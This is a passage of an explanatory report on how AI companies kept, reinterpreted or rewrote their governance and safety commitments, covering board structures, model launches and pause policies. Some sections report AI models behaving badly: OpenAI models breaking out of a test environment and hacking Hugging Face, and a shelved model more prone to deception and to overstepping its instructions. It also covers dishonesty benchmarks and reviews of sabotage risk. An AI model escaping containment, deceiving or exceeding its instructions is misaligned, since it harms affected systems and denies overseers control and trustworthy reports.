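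Altman returned to OpenAI four days after its board removed him, following an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, concludes from this that oversight mechanisms may be weaker than they look.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board but could have ended up with most of the company's workforce. The directors had the legal right to keep Altman out, but doing so risked leaving OpenAI with almost no employees.

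The board also explained very little. Employees had to weigh one vague accusation against the chief executive's popularity and, for many of them, the value of their shares. A fuller explanation might not have changed the result, but it would have given potential supporters a reason to back the board.

An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, which makes it hard to treat the episode as a defeat for AI safety. The directors also agreed to the settlement, so nobody took away their legal authority by force. The episode therefore did not test the nonprofit's promise to put its mission ahead of profit, although the board's power to remove a chief executive clearly failed in practice.

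OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose, in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

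Many people sit on both boards, though. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the commercial board but not vote on it.

Altman or someone he designates still normally decides whether to release a model. To stop a launch against his wishes, the committee would have to overrule a chief executive who returned less than a week after an earlier board fired him.

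### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no monetary value but lets it elect directors. At first it could elect one of the five, then two, and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

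The five trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first group, and trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the business.

Anthropic called the trust's design an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power.

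Much of the detail about Anthropic's trust was still secret in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, noted that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could conceivably limit which directors the trust may choose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions. The public documents support a weaker claim, that the trust gets notice and then has to act through its directors.

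By then the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, so Anthropic had met its deadline early. But one of those four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

### The stock-market filing

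Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects most directors. One new share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Public investors have little say at Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google mainly hold nonvoting shares. The founders' share disappears only once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

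The filing also limits the trust's control over one of its four directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust appoints this "designated" director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. This seat decides the majority, because the founders' three directors and a fourth acceptable to employees would outnumber the trust's other three.

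Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is using an exemption, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Anthropic says it gives the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure protects the company from investors who want faster profits. An employee vote could also check trustees who choose badly, since nobody outside the trust elects them. OpenAI's staff had no vote and got their way by threatening to leave, so giving employees a formal role may be more orderly. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to oppose a director who would delay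 a profitable model.

### Who the trustees are

The trust's independence depends heavily on its members. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, banning trustees from owning shares protects their independence less if they can later take a well-paid job at the company.

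The trust has also lost expertise in AI safety. Christiano was one of its first members, before he joined OpenAI's foundation. In October 2026 its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They may be good judges of character and institutions, but they would probably need outside help to challenge Anthropic's technical case for releasing a model.

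The promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board is best described as **amended**, because employees can now decide the seat that majority depends on. The trust's ability to hold Anthropic to its mission is **untested**, since the trustees have had no public dispute with the founders or investors. It is also unclear who would settle such a dispute over a dangerous model. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that executives defer to the board on whether to release one.

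## Product launches checked against testing and disclosure promises

Most AI companies have promised to test each model before releasing it and tell the public what they found. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than promises about classified contracts, because launches are public and most safety reports are dated.

| Launch | Promise and starting date | Release | Missing or shortened step |
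|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | Review by a joint safety board (2021) | Late 2022 | The board had not approved it |
| GPT-4o | Thorough safety tests (July 2023) | 13 May 2024 | OpenAI did the tests in one week |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public report on major releases (July 2023) | 25 March 2025 | The report came 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | Public report on major releases (July 2023) | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
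| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dishonesty rate below 50% (20 August 2025) | Late August 2025 | The rate was 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | New safety evaluations after a big improvement (framework of September 2025) | 12 February 2026 | No published safety evaluations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards for "critical" abilities (April 2025) | September 2026 | None known, and OpenAI slowed the release |

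### Bing and the joint safety board

In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models "in advance of their first release". Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this review.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the board had not cleared it. In 2024, Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the test used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that Bing had run a small test of an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

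Microsoft broke the two companies' own rule, but the rule seems to have been private at the time, so it was not a published commitment like those in the other cases.

Microsoft could have taken the Indian test as a warning. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai reported signs that the chatbot had already run into serious problems there by late 2022. OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023). Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023 anyway, and it was soon insulting users, lying to them and claiming to identify its enemies. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's replies and worked for several months before it could allow long conversations again. No known public promise set a standard for the chatbot to meet before launch, so this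 case also gets no outcome.

### One week for GPT-4o

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had publicly promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it had published a framework for catching catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply the framework.

Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

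A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week was enough to finish them, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in advance and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This sensible precaution makes the launch party look less reckless, but OpenAI also warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

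OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". The outcome probably counts as **reinterpreted**, because OpenAI took a promise of rigorous testing to mean whatever testing its team could finish before a fixed launch date. It is a close call because neither promise specified how long testing should take.

OpenAI also said that it would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, according to Storyboard18, the Financial Times cited eight people who said testers had recently been getting only a few days. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests faster. If the eight people are right, OpenAI broke its promise, even though its explanation may be true and a few days of automated tests could be more thorough than a week of manual ones.

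### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

In the White House pledge, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the existing frontier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without such a report, while saying that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought the pledge almost certainly covered the model.

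On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them once the model was ready for full production. But TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google released a short model card on 16 April but did not publish detailed results until a 17-page update on 28 April.

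That August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release.

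*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argues that Google also broke part of the Seoul pledge. Signatories had agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks, but Google did not answer when reporters asked about this in April. This comes close to a breach, but the clause does not clearly require an answer for each model, and Google did eventually give one.

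Google's best defence is that neither pledge required it to publish a report on launch day. That is literally true, but most people would take a promise to report on a release to mean they could read the report when they started using the model. The outcome is **reinterpreted**.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

Three weeks after Google's launch, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no plans to publish a system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, although it released those two models two days after GPT-4.1.

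The White House commitment covers only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, but it probably did not meet that standard, so this launch leaves the promise **untested**. Users who had come to expect a system card with every OpenAI model did not get one for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI had never promised one for every model.

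### xAI's deadline and its 50% limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made two promises that are much easier to check. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft of a safety framework, as TechCrunch described in a passage quoted by 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the date passed without one. The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days late. xAI **breached** its deadline.

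Under its finished framework, xAI (2025) would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of about 1,000 questions that puts a model under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

Within days, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and the same card notes that people could use this one for general chat. It also seems unwise to tolerate dishonesty in a coding model that works by itself on someone's files.

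xAI dated the card six days after the limit. The outcome is **breached**, and it is among the clearest in the history of these promises because both numbers come from xAI.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored just under the limit. The Midas Project gives the model's *honesty* rate as 49%, but LLM Stats' *MASK* lists a score of 0.51, so 49% is more likely the dishonesty rate. In December xAI (2025) reissued the framework with the limit unchanged. Six months later xAI (2026) replaced the section on loss of control with one that mentions benchmarks but gives no number. xAI now releases a model if it judges the risks "acceptable". The limit was therefore **amended** as well as breached.

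*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post published about two weeks after the framework, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether a model might cause a catastrophe. If so, xAI could have met its MASK limit every time without making its models much safer.

### The Midas Project's review

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 review by the watchdog group The Midas Project, sorts recent cases into companies that evaded their rules, ignored them or changed them. It lists xAI's coding model as a case of ignoring the rules and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as a case of evading them. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 amid a dispute over which safeguards the company's framework required.

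A Google launch from the same month did too. Google's practice had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) in August 2025 and a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), in November. Then on 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems.

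The Gemini 3 Deep Think update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covered the model's abilities in subjects such as chemistry and quantum mechanics.

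Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been using an unannounced new model for seven days.

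Her inference is plausible but not proven. A model can score much higher by using more computing power on each question, so Gemini 3 Pro is not the fairest comparison. But the previous version of Deep Think scored 45.1%, and nearly doubling that looks like a "material increase" whichever underlying model it used. The framework required Google to run evaluations but not to publish them, and Google says it ran them. The outcome is **reinterpreted** because Google first responded as though the old evaluations covered a large improvement.

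Gallagher thinks commitments "seem to give way" when they get in the way of a launch. Her cases support this, but she collected violations and policy changes, so she probably missed launches that companies delayed to keep a commitment.

### Launches that companies delayed or limited

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of a model whose weights would be free for anyone to download. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*, Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and added, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that this was the second delay in four weeks and that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released a rival model that same week.

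It is unclear whether a published commitment caused the delay. Altman attributed it to the risk of an irreversible step and did not cite OpenAI's framework. A careful company without a framework might have delayed too. But OpenAI had promised to test its models before release, and it delayed this one for more testing even though that gave a competitor more time, so the promise counts as **kept under test**.

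GPT-6 Astra is a stronger case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating. Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

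OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. Its other safeguards could mistake ordinary customers' legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing group. OpenAI's promise of stronger safeguards before release was **kept under test**.

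In July, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several experts thought those models had already reached the critical level, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer when asked. The framework's definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the attack qualified. OpenAI applied its rule to Astra 13 days after that article, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the attack. If the experts were right, OpenAI should have acted sooner, but outsiders do not have the test results to settle the question.

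Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task. Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one making this decision.

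The "bar" seems to have been OpenAI's own judgement, since no published threshold is known to have required the cancellation. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company was cautious, but weaker evidence that written promises work. Some other limits were mandatory, such as the emergency restrictions that the US government imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in summer 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

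### When a release is a release

Most of these disputes are about what a few undefined words mean. Google said that an "experimental" model was not yet a full release, and later said that a much-improved Deep Think was still the old model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not "frontier".

Each of these distinctions has a legitimate use. A company may want a few hundred volunteers to try an unfinished model before it writes a final report, but offering a model to hundreds of millions of people isn't a small trial, even if the company calls it one. Nobody needs a new safety report after every small fix, either. But the company itself decides when a distinction applies, usually after someone has complained.

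The British legislators asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. That definition would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also wanted a fixed timetable for reports, the names of outside testers, and the dates of their tests.

The Seoul pledge set no deadline for safety reports, so it is impossible to name the day on which a late report became a breach. OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025 and published its report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay was longer for Grok 4. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks later.

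Requiring a report on launch day could make staff rush the evaluations, which was the complaint about GPT-4o. A deadline a month after launch would reduce that pressure, but it wouldn't prove that the tests came before the launch, which matters more for safety than the date of the report. A company could instead publish a short, dated summary of its tests at launch and the details within a month.

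### Whether dates and numbers helped

In these cases, companies kept dated or countable promises no more often than vague ones. xAI missed its deadline and broke its 50% limit. By METR's count, several signatories of the Seoul pledge still had no safety framework ten months after the deadline. Companies mostly reinterpreted the vaguer promises about testing and reporting.

This comparison unfairly favors vague promises, since no test result could contradict a promise to be "rigorous". Two of the clearest breaches come from one company, xAI, so they may be evidence about xAI more than about deadlines.

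When a promise was precise, people could see how badly a company had missed it. Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late, while xAI finished its framework 102 days late.

OpenAI kept its rule for Astra, even though the rule included no date or number. The rule required specific action once a model reached a defined level of ability, which left less room to argue about the response than about whether a model had reached that level. OpenAI still made that judgment itself, and deciding that Astra had reached the level meant slowing down its own product.

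## Promises to pause development and how they were rewritten

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because its framework required safeguards that were not yet ready. The strictest rule of this kind is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards exist. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. It never announced a pause under that commitment.

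### How the 2023 promise worked

In a pause commitment, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, lists the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and promises to pause development if it lacks those safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2 and began preparing for ASL-3.

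A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A model counted even if it met either condition only with extra training or tools, as long as these cost less than 1% of the original training.

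The tests had to give warning early enough for Anthropic to stop development before a model became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test again each time a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold. It also wanted the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that passed would be below 100 and would be tested again before it reached 400.

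At ASL-3, Anthropic required enough security to keep criminals from stealing a model's weights and make theft expensive for states. Without that security, it would have to stop training, because a thief could misuse even an unreleased model. It also required expert red-teaming and automated misuse detection, but if it lacked only these, it could keep training and delay the release.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the requirements in its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, the company described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

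Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the 2023 policy that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". According to GovAI, Anthropic allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore depended partly on competitors' behaviour for the 16 months before Anthropic removed it, although many people still thought it was unconditional.

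### Anthropic's record under the old policy

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy reported several lapses besides the evaluations that finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. These commitments count as **breached**, although Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin was more serious than the three-day delay, because the margin was meant to guarantee time to stop.

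Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, less than eight weeks later. This report rates the outcome as **amended**.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before that launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company working for a state.

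Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. That ranking is reasonable, but an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people a model without safeguards.

The timing makes it look as though Anthropic could not meet the wider standard by launch day, but it may have reviewed the details simply because it was about to apply the standard for the first time. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right. Either way, the outcome for the security requirement is **amended**.

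Anthropic activated the remaining safeguards as a precaution, because it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule this out. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic kept its promise to have release safeguards ready when that promise was tested. The test was fairly mild, since Anthropic later wrote that it had met the standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

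In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary by ai.rud.is. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result, but still rated the risk no higher than low. If the gap left models that needed ASL-3 safeguards without some of them, Anthropic breached its policy for most of a year, apparently by accident.

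### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 changed what happens when the company reaches a threshold without the right safeguards:

| | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are missing | Anthropic pauses training or delays the release | Anthropic explains in a report whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends them to the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
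| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from looser safeguards and may raise them |
| A model could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks | No specific requirement |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and a promise to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety measures before going ahead.

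If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic says it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This adds very little, because a company can stop its own work without a policy.

### What Anthropic added

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular risk reports and a limited requirement for external review.

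The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than completing one, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

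The risk reports are a bigger improvement. In them, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models add just as much. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

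Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, about ten days before the six-month deadline. This promise is **untested**, because there is no sign that publishing on time required Anthropic to give anything up.

External review is required only in the narrow circumstances described in the first section. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers.

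### The argument for removing the pause

Anthropic mainly argued that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

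It gave two further reasons. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

The other reason was that a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

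According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried that a company that must pause or spend heavily after crossing a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had already considered and rejected a version of it in 2023. The company had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar requirements by the time the expensive safeguards were due. Several companies did publish similar frameworks, but the US government moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness.

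Another weakness of the argument is that any developer can use it if it considers itself more careful than whoever would overtake it. If every developer uses it, none will pause, and Anthropic cannot fix that alone.

### GovAI and the critics

Two authors at GovAI disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. They also valued the new reports, especially the reporting on internal models.

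They were still seriously concerned that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic could release a model with unacceptable risks and suffer less damage to its reputation. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits high risk and justifies a release anyway would probably attract much less attention. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

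GovAI's analysis also suggests that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases especially capable models. These suggestions are good because neither depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's argument explains why it dropped the demanding promises, but not why it added so few easier ones.

Other critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise and complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic had advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature and put the exception in a footnote.

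By the definitions used here, though, the pause commitment was **amended**, because no known event had required a pause under the old text. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite removed that threshold. Anthropic may have removed it because its models were about to cross it, but the company had openly discussed the difficulty and had already begun writing the extra risk reports it had promised for such models.

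The rewrite also appeared on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. There is no public evidence that either event caused the other, and completely rewriting a 19-page policy takes much longer than a day.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI also promised to stop developing a model if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards, and not to release one whose risk was still "high". In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

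Under OpenAI's own conditions for using this clause, it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause applies only after a release, while Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. The outcome is **amended**. OpenAI still slowed Astra in 2026, so a company that has an exception won't necessarily use it.

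Google DeepMind's promise was less definite from the start. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google's promise is therefore also rated **amended**. The added clause leaves Google more room than OpenAI's clause leaves OpenAI, because Google set no conditions for using it.

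In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model offered the same dangerous help, Meta could argue that its own no longer qualified, even without a separate clause making an exception for competition.

In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. Axios reported that they called this "moving the goalposts". Meta's promise also counts as **amended**, based on their finding.

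The finding combines quite different changes. Anthropic removed its general promise, while OpenAI and Google made theirs conditional. GovAI researchers worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse, but OpenAI and Google had added their exceptions about a year earlier, and Anthropic had widened its own exception before either of them. This order doesn't establish that any company copied another, since all four companies faced similar competition.

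### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on honest reporting, so outside reviewers matter more than before. METR did most of the outside reviewing in 2026. It is not a complete outsider, because under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and advised Anthropic on the 2023 version.

In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all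 of the work itself.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. For its next two reviews, METR had much more access to internal data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.

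### What the August report left out

METR published both reviews on 5 November. One concerned the August risk report, in which Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also called a figure above two plausible.

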